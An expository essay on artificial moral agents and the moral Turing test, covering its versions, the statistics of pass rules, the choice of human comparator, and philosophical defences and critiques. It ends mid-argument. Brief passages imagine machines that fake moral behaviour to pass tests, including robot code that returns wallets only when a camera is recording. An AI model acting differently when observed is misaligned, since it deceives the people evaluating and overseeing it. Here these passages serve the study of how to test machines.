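# Artificial moral agents and the requirement to be no less moral than a human

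## The moral Turing test and the requirement to be no less moral than a person

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine whose choices people can assess as morally better or worse. Possible examples include software that decides which patient a doctor sees first and a car that chooses between braking and swerving. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious, or that anyone could hold it responsible for what it does. But whoever builds or buys such a machine needs a standard for deciding whether it behaves well enough.

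Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in their 2000 paper *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. Judges compare a machine's conduct with a person's, without being told which is which, and the machine passes if they do not find it the less moral of the two. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over this human-level threshold ever since. Some find it too lenient, while others doubt that it makes sense to assess machines by comparing them with people at all.

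The paper grew out of a more technical question. Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had mostly worked on animal cognition, told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that he first wanted to know whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. He was not an ethicist, so he took the idea to Varner, who was. Immanuel Kant held that the moral worth of an act depends on the principle behind it, while Jeremy Bentham judged an act by how much happiness it produces. Ethicists have not settled which theory is correct, but a programmer who wants to build in the correct one has to choose between them, and so does an examiner who wants to mark the program's answers.

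### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A watch and a person are agents in very different senses. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. Moor (2007) explains them with everyday examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*.

Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for enslaved boys as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. For example, a cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out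 a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are Moor's main example.

None of these labels implies that a machine is morally good. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor points out that a home computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit *unethical* agent, and the same machine can be ethical at one time and unethical at another.

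A street-sweeping machine that swallows a wallet lying on the pavement is an ethical impact agent. If the machine has a sensor that stops its brushes for anything wallet-shaped, it is an implicit ethical agent. A delivery robot is an explicit ethical agent if it can weigh the owner's loss against the delay to its deliveries, and can choose between taking the wallet to the address on the driving licence and taking it to the nearest police station. A pedestrian who finds the wallet is a full ethical agent.

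An artificial moral agent does not have to be a full ethical agent. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit ethical agents, since full ones might never exist and implicit ones require too little of the designer. He also allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) likewise put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, and saw the engineering challenge as getting artificial agents to act *as if* they were moral agents. They disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. They thought the work could go ahead regardless, because people need protection from autonomous systems that do harm in ignorance, even if such systems are perhaps no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire.

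Whether anyone owes the machine anything is a separate matter. Robert Sparrow's *The Turing triage test* (2004) sets out a test of moral standing based on when a computer could take the place of a human being in a moral dilemma. Something can have standing without agency, like an infant, who makes no moral choices, or agency without standing, as a delivery robot could. People also disagree about whether anyone should build artificial moral agents at all. Formosa and Ryan review the arguments on both sides in *Making Moral Machines* and favour continuing the work responsibly.

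### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question "can machines think?". An interrogator exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and may ask anything to tell them apart. The psychologist Eyal Aharoni, summarising Turing's view for SciTechDaily, said that if the interrogator cannot tell which is which, the computer should count as intelligent. Turing predicted that computers might pass the test by 2000, the year the moral version appeared.

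Running the game doesn't require a definition of thinking, because the interrogator needs only an ordinary sense of how people talk. Hiding the two parties (called blinding in experiments) also stops an interrogator who dislikes machines from marking one down for being a machine.

### From conversation to conduct to comparison

Allen, Varner and Zinser first restricted Turing's game to conversation about morality. In this **conversation version**, the interrogator might ask both parties what a person should do after finding a wallet containing eighty dollars, and whether the answer changes if the owner is rich, the finder is hungry, or nobody is watching. The machine counts as a moral agent by this criterion if interrogators cannot identify it more accurately than chance, which is half the time with two candidates. A hundred interrogators guessing blindly would average fifty correct answers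 and would reach 59 or more less than one time in twenty, so about 59 correct answers would be enough to start suspecting that they can tell the difference.

This design was meant to bypass disagreement about ethical standards. A follower of Kant and a follower of Bentham may give different reasons for returning the wallet, and may think poorly of each other's reasons, but both can serve as interrogators because they only have to identify the machine, which is a question of fact.

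A man who intends to keep the eighty dollars can still explain very well why he ought to hand them in, so a good explanation doesn't show how an agent would act. The three authors therefore described an **action version**, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by an AMA. Whoever prepares the descriptions first removes every reference that would identify the agents, such as wheels or wages. In one pair, for example, both agents found a wallet. One went to the address on the driving licence and handed everything over, and the other took out the cash and dropped the rest into a postbox. The judge says which agent is the machine, and if judges get this right more often than chance, the machine has failed.

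Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the various versions of the test assess an agent's conversational ability and not its performance of morally significant actions. This objection is fair to the conversation version but applies less well to the action version, in which the judge reads descriptions of what the agents really did. Even then, the judge has only the descriptions and depends on whoever wrote them.

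The action version has a worse problem, which Allen and his co-authors identified themselves. A machine can fail because it is recognisably better than people. Suppose the delivery robot returns every wallet with the cash inside, while people keep the cash one time in three. A judge who suspects that machines are more honest can name the other agent as the machine whenever one keeps the money. This happens in a third of the pairs, and the judge is right each time. In the remaining two-thirds, both agents return the cash, so the judge guesses and is right half the time. Overall, the judge is right two times in three, well above chance, so the robot fails, though it could pass if it kept the cash from a random third of the wallets it found.

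The **comparative moral Turing test** (cMTT) keeps the anonymous pairs but changes the question. The judge now says whether one agent is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if the judge does not report it as the less moral one. If the robot returned the wallet and the person kept the cash, the comparison does not count against the robot, even if the judge guesses that the honest agent is the robot. The same is true if both returned the wallet, since neither is less moral.

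This repair creates a new problem. The comparative test makes judges rely on their own moral standards, whereas in the conversation and action versions their answers are factually right or wrong. If the robot finished an urgent delivery of medicine before returning the wallet, and the person went straight to the owner's door, two conscientious judges could rank them differently. The comparative test therefore brings back some of the disagreement that the conversation version was meant to avoid. I think the disagreement is milder, since judges need to agree only on which of two actions is worse and can differ over why.

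The pass rule must also specify whether it applies in aggregate, so that better actions offset worse ones, or in every case, so that the machine may never do worse than the person. *Issues in robot ethics* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015), citing the 2000 paper, describes the aim as finding out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. This is much stricter than "not less moral", because it rules out both a single lapse and a tie. If a robot and a person both returned every wallet, the robot would meet the "not less moral" standard but would not be "unfailingly more moral".

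### What a pass is supposed to show

Such a test could serve two different purposes. One is to certify moral agency, and the conversation version was proposed for this purpose. Parthemore, in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking “natural” ethics*, sees the moral Turing test as an attempted litmus test for agency, and thought that no artefact existing at the time could pass it.

The other is a measure of how well the machine behaves, and the comparative test suits this purpose much better. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm call it a tool for risk assessment, useful to engineers trying to design what the 2000 paper calls "a morally praiseworthy agent". In their view, a system that passes a moral Turing test is only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. They draw on the computer scientist Drew McDermott's distinction between ethical reasoning, which a machine might do by applying principles,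 and ethical decision-making, which involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. The pedestrian could use the eighty dollars and the robot presumably could not, so when both hand the wallet in, the person may have resisted a temptation that the robot never had. A judge reading two anonymous descriptions cannot see this.

That looks like a serious gap if the purpose is to certify agency, but the owner of the wallet has little reason to care. Moor took the owner's view. If people need free will to overcome their baser impulses, he asked, why not build robots that lack those impulses?

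Allen's later work leans towards measurement too. In 2006 Allen, Wallach and Smit still listed the criteria for success in creating an AMA among the open questions. Beavers, in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, describes the moral Turing test as a way of judging that success, and notes that Wallach and Allen returned to the theme in *Moral Machines* (2009). The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes its stated goal, a discussion that "constructively guides the engineering task of designing AMAs". Wallach and Allen use a notion of functional morality on which even an autopilot has a little. This notion makes much more sense if the interest is in behaviour and how to improve it than if the aim is to sort true moral agents from false ones.

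Moor thought one could evaluate a robot by comparing its decisions with human ones, but he preferred to ask the robot for its justifications, because people so often disagree about the decisions themselves. If its justifications were at least as persuasive as those of *good* human decision-makers, that would be evidence that the robot was competent, but only in that area. He therefore measures the robot against someone better than average. In his 2007 essay, the comparison is with human judgements about what a robot should do, while in the later essay it is with the decisions of humans. This difference matters because the two standards are the same only if people expect the same of robots as they do of each other.

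Moor also cautioned that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what someone should eat for her next meal, yet she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. On the other hand, he thought a robot might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than the people in charge did. Passing any test of this sort shows at most that a robot is competent to make a decision, not that it should be allowed to make it.

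Views differ on whether machines need only match human moral conduct. Some hold that a machine that behaves as well as a person behaves well enough, and Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* defends the test against its critics. Others think ordinary human conduct is too low a standard, a worry that Allen, Varner and Zinser raised about their own test. Jonathan Dancy, replying to Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines*, asked for machines that respond as the wise and virtuous would. Another approach is to choose the standard from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the affected people one will be. Critics such as Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject the moral Turing test as a framework and would assess machines in some other way. Others doubt that the same norms apply to people and machines. This doubt is supported by the experiments in *How Humans Judge Machines*, where Americans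 judged people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

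## What "no less moral than a human" requires

The forum post *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest* quotes the comparative test's pass rule from the 2000 paper. The rule is clear enough for one judge and one pair of actions, but a real test would use many pairs, and judges would name the machine in some and the person in others. The quoted passage gives no method for combining those verdicts into a pass or a fail.

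A machine can meet the requirement under the **aggregate reading** but fail it under the **every-case reading**, because only the aggregate reading allows better actions to offset worse ones.

### The aggregate reading

Under the simplest aggregate rule, the machine fails if judges name it as less moral in more than half of the pairs. This rule is too crude because a machine exactly as moral as people could fail by chance. If each verdict is effectively a coin toss, such a machine has a 41 percent chance of failing a test of 20 pairs.

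An examiner might therefore borrow the usual rule from experimental psychology and fail the machine only if judges name it *significantly* more often than the person. Suppose they name the machine in 14 of 20 pairs. If judges were equally likely to name either, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 12 percent of the time (two-sided binomial test, p ≈ 0.12). Researchers normally want this figure below 5 percent before they call a difference significant, so the machine passes. If judges instead name the machine in 140 of 200 pairs, the proportion is the same, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in ten million tests, so the machine fails.

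The same machine passed the smaller test because 20 pairs are too few to show much, and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. A machine that judges would name in 70 percent of all possible pairs has a 58 percent chance of passing the 20-pair test, so a company that wanted its machine to pass would have reason to ask for a short test.

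One safeguard is to calculate the necessary sample size beforehand. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared written moral evaluations by people with evaluations by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They predicted, among other things, that participants would do no better than chance at identifying the computer's answers. A small study can appear to confirm such a prediction because it has too few participants to detect a difference. They calculated that they needed at least 197 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, which is a split of about 60 to 40 for a choice between two options.

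A better safeguard is to reverse the burden of proof, as medical researchers do when they test whether a cheaper or gentler drug works about as well as the standard one. In a **non-inferiority test**, the new drug passes only if the data rule out its being worse than the standard drug by more than a margin the researchers set in advance.

For a moral comparison, let *m* be the share of pairs in which judges name the machine as less moral, and *h* the share in which they name the human. The remaining pairs are ties. The difference is *d* = *m* − *h*, and with *n* independent pairs an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from

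*d* − 1.96 × √((*m* + *h* − *d*²) / *n*) to *d* + 1.96 × √((*m* + *h* − *d*²) / *n*).

The machine passes only if the upper end is below the margin. Suppose the margin is ten percentage points and the test has 400 pairs. Judges name the machine in 150, the human in 160 and neither in 90. The difference is −2.5 points, slightly in the machine's favour, and the upper end is about 6 points, so the machine passes. With the same proportions but only 40 pairs, the upper end would be about 25 points and the machine would fail, so a short test now makes passing harder rather than easier.

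This rule has two drawbacks. If judges never call a tie, a machine that is exactly as moral as people needs about 800 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of passing with a ten-point margin. A machine that is demonstrably less moral than people can also pass if the test is large enough. If judges name the machine as less moral in 5,200 of 10,000 pairs, the interval for the difference runs from 2 to 6 points. The machine is almost certainly less moral than people, but it passes because the whole interval is below ten points.

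With a margin of zero, which sounds closer to "no less moral", a machine would pass only if the test showed it was *better* than people, and one that was exactly equal would pass only about one time in forty. No finite test can establish exact equality, so someone has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, how much worse than a person a machine may be.

A test also needs many situations if it is meant to show how a machine behaves across those it will encounter at work, and extra judges are a poor substitute. Aharoni and colleagues analysed answers from 286 participants, who all read the same ten pairs of passages, giving 2,860 verdicts on each question about quality. That is a lot of evidence about how American adults judge those ten pairs, but much less about how they would judge an eleventh.

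### The every-case reading

People who say that a machine must be no less moral than a human may mean something stricter than that it does at least as well overall. If software treats a patient worse than a nurse would have, the patient gets no comfort from learning that it treated other patients better. On the every-case reading, this complaint counts, because the machine fails the requirement if it does worse than a human would have in even one case.

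Judges make mistakes. Suppose a machine is as good as the person in every pair, but in each pair there is a 5 percent chance that the judge wrongly names it as less moral. Its probability of passing 100 pairs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. An equally good human in the machine's place would also fail more than 99 times in 100. The error rate would have to be below 0.7 percent for either to have an even chance of passing all 100 pairs.

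A panel of judges that decides by majority makes fewer errors than a single judge. If three judges each have a 5 percent chance of error, and they err independently, their majority verdict is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. The machine's chance of passing all 100 pairs then rises to about 48 percent, and with panels of five it reaches 89 percent.

But judges don't always err independently. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a machine could fail just by expressing a controversial view, such as atheism, which religious judges might take for a moral defect. Adding more judges from the same congregation would make that verdict more certain but no more accurate.

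The every-case reading also raises the standard far above matching a person. If each pair contains a different person, a few of them will have behaved unusually well. A robot that returns every wallet promptly will at some point be compared with someone who returned the wallet, noticed that the owner was upset and stayed for an hour to help her cancel her bank cards. To pass, the robot has to match the best of a hundred people on the occasions when they behaved best.

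Gerdes and Øhrstrøm doubt that any system could pass a moral Turing test in every setting. They cite the logician Arthur Prior, who held that people could infer their obligations automatically only if they had complete knowledge of the situation and the relevant moral rules. No engineer can give a system such knowledge. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm therefore expect that people will always be able to find special cases in which a system fails outside the setting it was designed for. If so, the every-case reading makes sense only within a defined area of work, and only if someone reviews each apparent failure before it counts.

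### Severity

Both readings treat all lapses alike, so on the aggregate reading an agent can pass despite a terrible one. For example, judges might compare a delivery robot with human couriers in 100 pairs. In 60 of them the robot is slightly more considerate, perhaps because it closes a gate that the courier leaves open. In 39 neither is better. In the last one, both come across an injured cyclist on an empty road. The courier stops to help, but the robot drives round her to keep to its schedule. The judges name the human as less moral 60 times and the robot once, so the robot passes by a wide margin.

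The obvious fix is to weight each pair by how much is at stake. Pair *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is +1 if the machine did worse, −1 if the human did worse and 0 for a tie. The machine's score is the sum of *wᵢxᵢ*, and it fails if the total is above zero. If an open gate has a weight of 1 and an abandoned cyclist has a weight of 1,000, the robot scores 1,000 − 60 = 940 and fails. If the cyclist's weight is only 50, the robot scores −10 and passes. The result depends on whether leaving her on the road is more than sixty times as bad as leaving a gate open, and the judges' verdicts don't include that information.

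Designers of ethical machines have run into the same difficulty. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a 2004 proposal by Anderson and colleagues for a program that scores each possible action against up to seven duties taken from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including keeping promises, being just and not harming others. The value for each duty is the product of intensity, duration and probability. An examiner could use a similar formula to set the weights, but someone would still have to rate the intensity of a broken promise and a broken leg on the same scale. The proposal weighs the duties against each other using what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This means going back and forth between principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit, and two careful people could do this and reach different weights.

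With any finite weight, enough closed gates would still outweigh the robot's treatment of the cyclist. At a weight of 1,000, it would take 1,001. Most people would say that no number of closed gates is enough. An examiner who agrees can apply the every-case reading to grave wrongs and the aggregate reading to everything else. This combination seems more sensible than either reading alone, but the examiner then has to draw a line between grave and minor wrongs, and people will dispute the cases near it.

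Grave wrongs are also rare, so an ordinary test may not include one. If the robot abandons an injured person once in every 10,000 deliveries, 100 randomly chosen deliveries have a 99 percent chance of containing no such case. An examiner would need about 30,000 deliveries without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. The examiner can stage emergencies instead of waiting for them, but then has to guess which ones the robot would handle badly.

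### The choice of comparator

"A human" could mean almost anyone. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which patient the doctor sees first, and the software lets a pushy patient go ahead of a sicker one in 8 of every 100 busy hours. The overstretched receptionist who now does the job at night does this in 12 of every 100. An average member of the public would do it in 30, a competent triage nurse in 5, and the most scrupulous nurse in the region in 1. The software is therefore more moral than the average person and the receptionist it would replace, but less moral than either nurse. Each of these four people is a defensible **comparator**.

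Even the average person, who seems the most natural choice, is an ambiguous standard. In the earlier example, people who found a wallet kept the cash one time in three. Suppose the robot also keeps it a third of the time, at random. Compared with a randomly chosen person, the robot does worse in two-ninths of cases and better in two-ninths, so overall it is no less moral. But if the average person is someone who always does what most people do, that person returns the cash. The robot then does worse in a third of cases and never does better, so it fails the requirement.

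At one point, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm ask whether the robot meets the ethical standards that human society normally considers acceptable. This compares the robot with a norm rather than with real people, whose behavior may fall well below it. For example, nearly everyone accepts that drivers should keep to the speed limit, but many drivers exceed it.

The humans in an experiment may also differ from those a headline about it suggests. Aharoni and colleagues collected their human answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained why each of ten actions was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then chose the best answers, looking for ones that had at least 150 characters, addressed the question, gave at least one moral reason, and seemed good and agreeable to the raters. GPT-4's answers were not selected this way, although the researchers limited them to 600 characters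 because the model's first attempts were much longer than the students'. GPT-4 was therefore compared with the best answers from a class of beginners. Those are harder to beat than the average student's answers, but the comparison is little evidence of how the model would do against a hospital ethicist.

Other researchers have compared AI with a much more distinguished human. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice on 50 ethical dilemmas, some from OpenAI's GPT-4o and some from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The Ethicist* column for *The New York Times*. They argued from the ratings that AI can pass a comparative moral Turing test. Marcus, a critic quoted in Scientific American, thought it "wrongheaded" to assume that casual crowd workers judge more reliably than Appiah. A rater who reads quickly might well reject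 an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

This objection is strong, and it applies to any exemplary comparator. Judges can recognise that a person who returned a wallet behaved better than one who emptied it. They are less able to recognise exceptional moral judgement, because it is exceptional, and may mark it down where it differs from their own. Using a more exemplary comparator therefore helps little unless the examiner also finds better judges, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

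For a practical decision, the most useful comparator is the person the machine would replace. If the hospital's real alternative to the software is the receptionist, patients will be better off with the software, even though a nurse would be better still. But this standard can be very low, because the worse the hospital staffs its desk, the easier it is for the software to pass. Sometimes there is nobody to replace, as when the desk is empty at three in the morning, and the alternative is to leave patients to sort out the queue themselves. Whether a machine should have to match moral heroes is part of the argument for a higher standard, but "no less moral than a human" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which human is the comparator.

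### Incomparable acts and circular verdicts

Aharoni and colleagues restate the pass rule slightly differently, so that the machine passes if judges find its moral quality equal to or greater than the human's. "Not less moral" means the same as "at least as moral" only if any two moral acts can be compared, which may not be possible. Any two heights can be compared, so a person who is not shorter than another must be as tall or taller.

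Suppose a dying man asks whether his estranged son has called, and the son has not. A nurse tells him the truth, and a care robot tells him a comforting lie. Many people would refuse to say that either act was less moral, because one was honest and the other was kind. To test whether they think the two acts are exactly equal, imagine that the nurse had told the truth a little more gently. That would have been better than what she did, so if her original act was exactly as good as the lie, the gentler version must be better than the lie. Someone who still can't rank the gentler version against the lie therefore considers the original acts incomparable, not equal.

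The robot then passes a "not less moral" rule but fails an "at least as moral" rule. An examiner needs to know which rule applies and to offer answer options that distinguish equality, incomparability and indecision. Participants in the GPT-4 study could choose either response or "no preference". A participant might pick "no preference" because the responses seemed equally good, because they seemed good in ways that cannot be compared, or because the participant could not decide.

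Because of incomparability, a manufacturer that compares each new model only with the previous one could make its robots less and less moral without ever failing a test. Suppose the first version of the care robot tells the truth gently, the second tells the comforting lie, and the third tells the truth bluntly. Judges do not find the second less moral than the first, or the third less moral than the second, so both updates pass. But the third version is plainly worse than the first.

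Panels of judges can create another problem even when every judge can rank every act. Suppose an agent is carrying urgent medicine when it finds a wallet with some private letters inside and no address on the outside. It could do one of three things:

- **Knock on doors.** The agent finds the owner after three hours without reading the letters, but the medicine arrives late.
- **Use the police.** The agent delivers the medicine on time and hands in the wallet unread, and the owner gets it back after a week.
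- **Read the letters.** The agent learns that the owner lives on its route, and returns the wallet within the hour with the medicine still on time.

Three judges rank these acts according to what matters most to them.

| What the judge cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, then a quick return | Knock on doors | Use the police | Read the letters |
| Medicine on time, then privacy | Use the police | Read the letters | Knock on doors |
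| A quick return | Read the letters | Knock on doors | Use the police |

Each ranking is consistent, but when the judges vote on pairs of acts, the majority's preferences form a cycle. Knocking on doors beats using the police, using the police beats reading the letters, and reading the letters beats knocking on doors, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this pattern in the eighteenth century.

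Whichever of the three acts a machine under test chooses, a majority would therefore find another act more moral. A robot that knocks on doors passes if the person it is paired with went to the police and fails if that person read the letters. Whoever selects the pairs can decide the result, and the robot is bound to fail on the every-case reading once it has been compared with people who did each of the three acts.

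It is hard to say how often this would happen. If three judges ranked three acts at random, they would produce a circle one time in 18. Real judges agree about robbery or cruelty much more than random rankings would, so circles should be rare where one act is obviously worse. They are more likely in cases like this one, where each act means sacrificing something different.

An examiner can rule out circles among three acts by failing the machine only when *more than* two-thirds of the judges name it as less moral. A circle would then need more than two-thirds of the panel to support each of its three verdicts. Fewer than a third of the judges would dissent from each verdict, so at least one judge would have to agree with all three, and that judge's own ranking would be circular. With only three judges, the machine fails only if they are unanimous, and the robot passes whichever of the three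 acts it chooses. However, the rule also lets a machine pass when exactly two-thirds of a large panel think it behaved worse than the person.

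## The case for accepting human-level conduct as enough

Suppose a hospital's triage software passes its test, meaning that judges do not find it less moral than the receptionist who now runs the queue at night. Calling this good enough could mean that the software acts morally, or that the hospital may let it run the queue. Neither conclusion follows from the other. Doctors can fairly toss a coin to decide which of two equally ill patients gets the last bed, though a coin does not act morally. And a visitor of excellent character still has no right to reorder the queue.

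### Whether a machine that passes acts morally

Bohn (2024) defends the moral Turing test as a good *sufficiency* test for whether a machine acts morally. On this view, passing is enough to show that it does, but failing doesn't show that it doesn't. Similarly, an hour of fluent conversation in Norwegian is enough to show that someone knows the language, but staying silent for an hour doesn't show that they don't.

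Bohn claims only that passing the test is enough for a machine to count as acting morally, so the worst problem with the action version of the test does not refute him. The robot that returned every wallet failed because judges could tell from its honesty that it was the machine. Its failure shows that passing isn't necessary for acting morally. To refute Bohn, a critic needs a machine that passes without acting morally.

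Spelled out, an argument from behaviour to acting morally needs four premises:

1. People judge whether another person acts morally from what that person says and does.
2. This evidence is good enough to justify the judgement, even though it is sometimes misleading.
3. A machine that passes a long and varied test supplies evidence that is just as good.
4. Nothing else that people know about the machine outweighs this evidence.

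Hardly anyone would dispute that people judge their neighbours by what they say and do, and are usually entitled to. It is much less clear that a test can supply equally good evidence, because a judge in the test may see ten short descriptions, whereas people watch a neighbour for years, often without his knowledge. Critics can also argue that something else outweighs the evidence, such as the machine not acting for the right reasons.

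The phrase "acts morally" is also ambiguous. It can mean acting as a moral agent, which a falling rock doesn't do, or it can mean acting well. A robot that keeps the cash from a random third of the wallets it finds can pass the action version of the test, because people do the same. Passing may show that the robot is a moral agent, but it can't show that the robot acts well, because the robot steals. A pass is enough to show that a robot acts well only if the people it is compared with also act well.

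Bohn does not believe that machines are conscious. In the University of Agder's *Skeptical about conscious machines*, an interview about his book on the philosophy of technology, he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet without becoming Hamlet. Anyone who holds this view and also accepts the sufficiency test has to accept either that a machine can act morally without being conscious or that no unconscious machine will ever pass.

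The idea that a machine could act morally without consciousness is easier to accept when its actions have real effects. A robot that imitates an honest person by handing back a real wallet has returned it, whereas an actor playing a generous man gives away only stage money. However, this defence works only for a test of conduct, because in the conversation version the machine only describes returning the wallet.

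### Turing's test and the moral version

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively on Turing, replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), which criticises the moral test by going back to Turing's own. The moral test owes much of its appeal to Turing's, so if Turing's test works for a reason that doesn't apply to morality, the moral test needs its own defence.

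Proudfoot's entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, *The Turing Test*, sets out three accounts of why Turing's test might work. On the behaviourist account, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive account, which Moor proposed in 1976, success in Turing's imitation game is *evidence* that the machine can imitate, or perhaps duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Proudfoot's own account, which she calls a response-dependence view, is that a machine thinks if people playing the game react to it as a thinking thing. In *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022), she bases this view on Turing's remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept".

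The behaviourist account would make Bohn's claim true by definition, but few people would accept the definition. An embezzler may keep perfect accounts for twenty years while he waits for a sum worth stealing. Until then he behaves just like his honest colleagues, but most people would still say he differs from them morally.

Response-dependence is plausible for some concepts but much more controversial for morality. A joke is funny if people with an ordinary sense of humour laugh at it, and perhaps intelligence is a little like that. But in a slave-owning society, an average judge might have approved of a machine that returned a runaway slave to his owner, and that approval would not have made the act right.

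The inductive account suits Bohn best, but it requires a good sufficiency test to be very hard to fake, because the value of a pass depends on how often impostors pass. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate machines really act morally, and 90 of them pass. If 20 percent of the 900 impostors also pass, then 180 of the 270 machines that passed are impostors, and a machine that passes has only a one in three chance of really acting morally. If only 2 percent of the impostors pass, the chance rises to 83 percent.

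Turing also set a different pass mark. He began with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether an interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a computer took the man's place. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman 30 percent of the time, a computer that deceives them 30 percent of the time does just as well, even though they identify it correctly far more often than chance. A moral test that closely followed this design might have a convicted swindler imitate an honest person and ask whether a machine deceives judges as often as he does, but matching him would show only that the machine was good at seeming honest.

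Comparisons like these can settle whether Turing's support extends to the moral test, but not whether passing it is sufficient for acting morally, because a test that Turing would have rejected might still be a good one. *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2025) is a three-page reply to Proudfoot. Even if Bohn were entirely right about how to interpret Turing, he would still need the premise that a test provides evidence as good as everyday acquaintance does.

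### Ethical behaviourism

To find out how often impostors pass, an examiner would need another way to recognise them. John Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* gives a reason to think that any other way will also rely on behaviour. He developed his theory, **ethical behaviourism**, to address the moral status of robots, specifically whether people could owe them anything.

He argues that if a robot consistently behaves much like something that people widely agree has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot the same status. Robots can behave this way, he says, so it can be right to give them significant moral status.

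Danaher argues that nobody can observe another creature's pain directly, so people have to infer it from behaviour. Even a neuroscientist who links a pattern of brain activity to pleasure has had to ask people in the scanner how they felt. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher doesn't deny that people and animals have inner experiences or that these may be the real basis of their moral status.

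Deception is still possible. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into the office complaining of a sore leg, but is seen the next day running down the street and jumping on the spot. His later behaviour reveals that he was faking. On this view, if a test is easy to fake, the solution is a longer and more searching one. If a machine passed every test that anyone could devise, nobody would have grounds for calling it an impostor.

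Under Danaher's theory, if a robot behaves in the same ways that lead people to ascribe rights and duties to someone else, they must either ascribe the same rights and duties to the robot or reconsider whether that behaviour was good evidence. The mention of duties seems to extend the theory to moral agency, since only an agent can have duties. But Danaher's arguments are about what people owe to robots, and several things change when the question is whether robots act morally.

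Danaher asks only that a robot's behavior be roughly equivalent to a person's, because people have the same moral status even though no two behave identically. That is reasonable for moral status, since a thief and the woman whose wallet he stole are both entitled not to be tortured. But a test of moral conduct is supposed to detect the difference between them, so rough equivalence to "a person" is very little evidence of whether a robot behaves well.

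Mistakes about moral status and moral agency also have different consequences. People who wrongly decide that a robot can suffer may take needless trouble over switching it off, whereas people who wrongly decide that it is a competent moral agent may put it in charge of patients. Someone who is unsure might therefore require less evidence to grant a robot moral status than to treat it as a moral agent.

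The robot's origins also matter more for agency than for moral status. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objected that a robot's behaviour expresses nothing as long as it can be explained by someone having programmed the robot to behave that way. Danaher replies that parents might one day design their baby's genes, and the baby would still have moral status. This is a strong reply about status, but when the question is agency, the programming may show that someone else made the relevant choices. Allen uses the term *operational morality* for machines whose designers have largely decided in advance what counts as acceptable behaviour. If a cash machine does not overcharge a customer, for example, its designers deserve most of the credit.

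In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) requires a robot to be independent of its programmers and operators to count as a moral agent. Its behaviour must also be impossible to explain without ascribing to it some predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm, and it must show an understanding of responsibility to another moral agent. Sullins thinks a robot could meet these requirements without being a person. A judge who reads anonymous descriptions of conduct could find some evidence of intention or responsibility, but could not tell how much of the conduct a programmer had chosen.

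Ethical behaviourism allows more kinds of evidence than the moral Turing test does. Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour because people can observe and record it. By the same reasoning, an examiner should be free to read a robot's code. If the code makes the robot return wallets only when a camera is recording, that is very good evidence about its character, but blinding hides such evidence from the judges. Danaher's theory therefore supports judging machines by what people can observe, but it doesn't imply that a blind comparison is enough.

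### The replacement argument

The hospital can decide who runs the queue without resolving any of this. Allen pointed out in his 2010 interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that machines were already approving card payments and allocating hospital resources, whether or not this counted as "really" making decisions.

The practical case for accepting human-level conduct rests on what happens if the hospital refuses the machine:

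1. Someone has to make the decision, and if the machine doesn't, a particular person will.
2. It is acceptable for that person to make it.
3. The machine would treat nobody worse than that person would.
4. If one arrangement is acceptable and another treats nobody worse, refusing the other requires a further reason.

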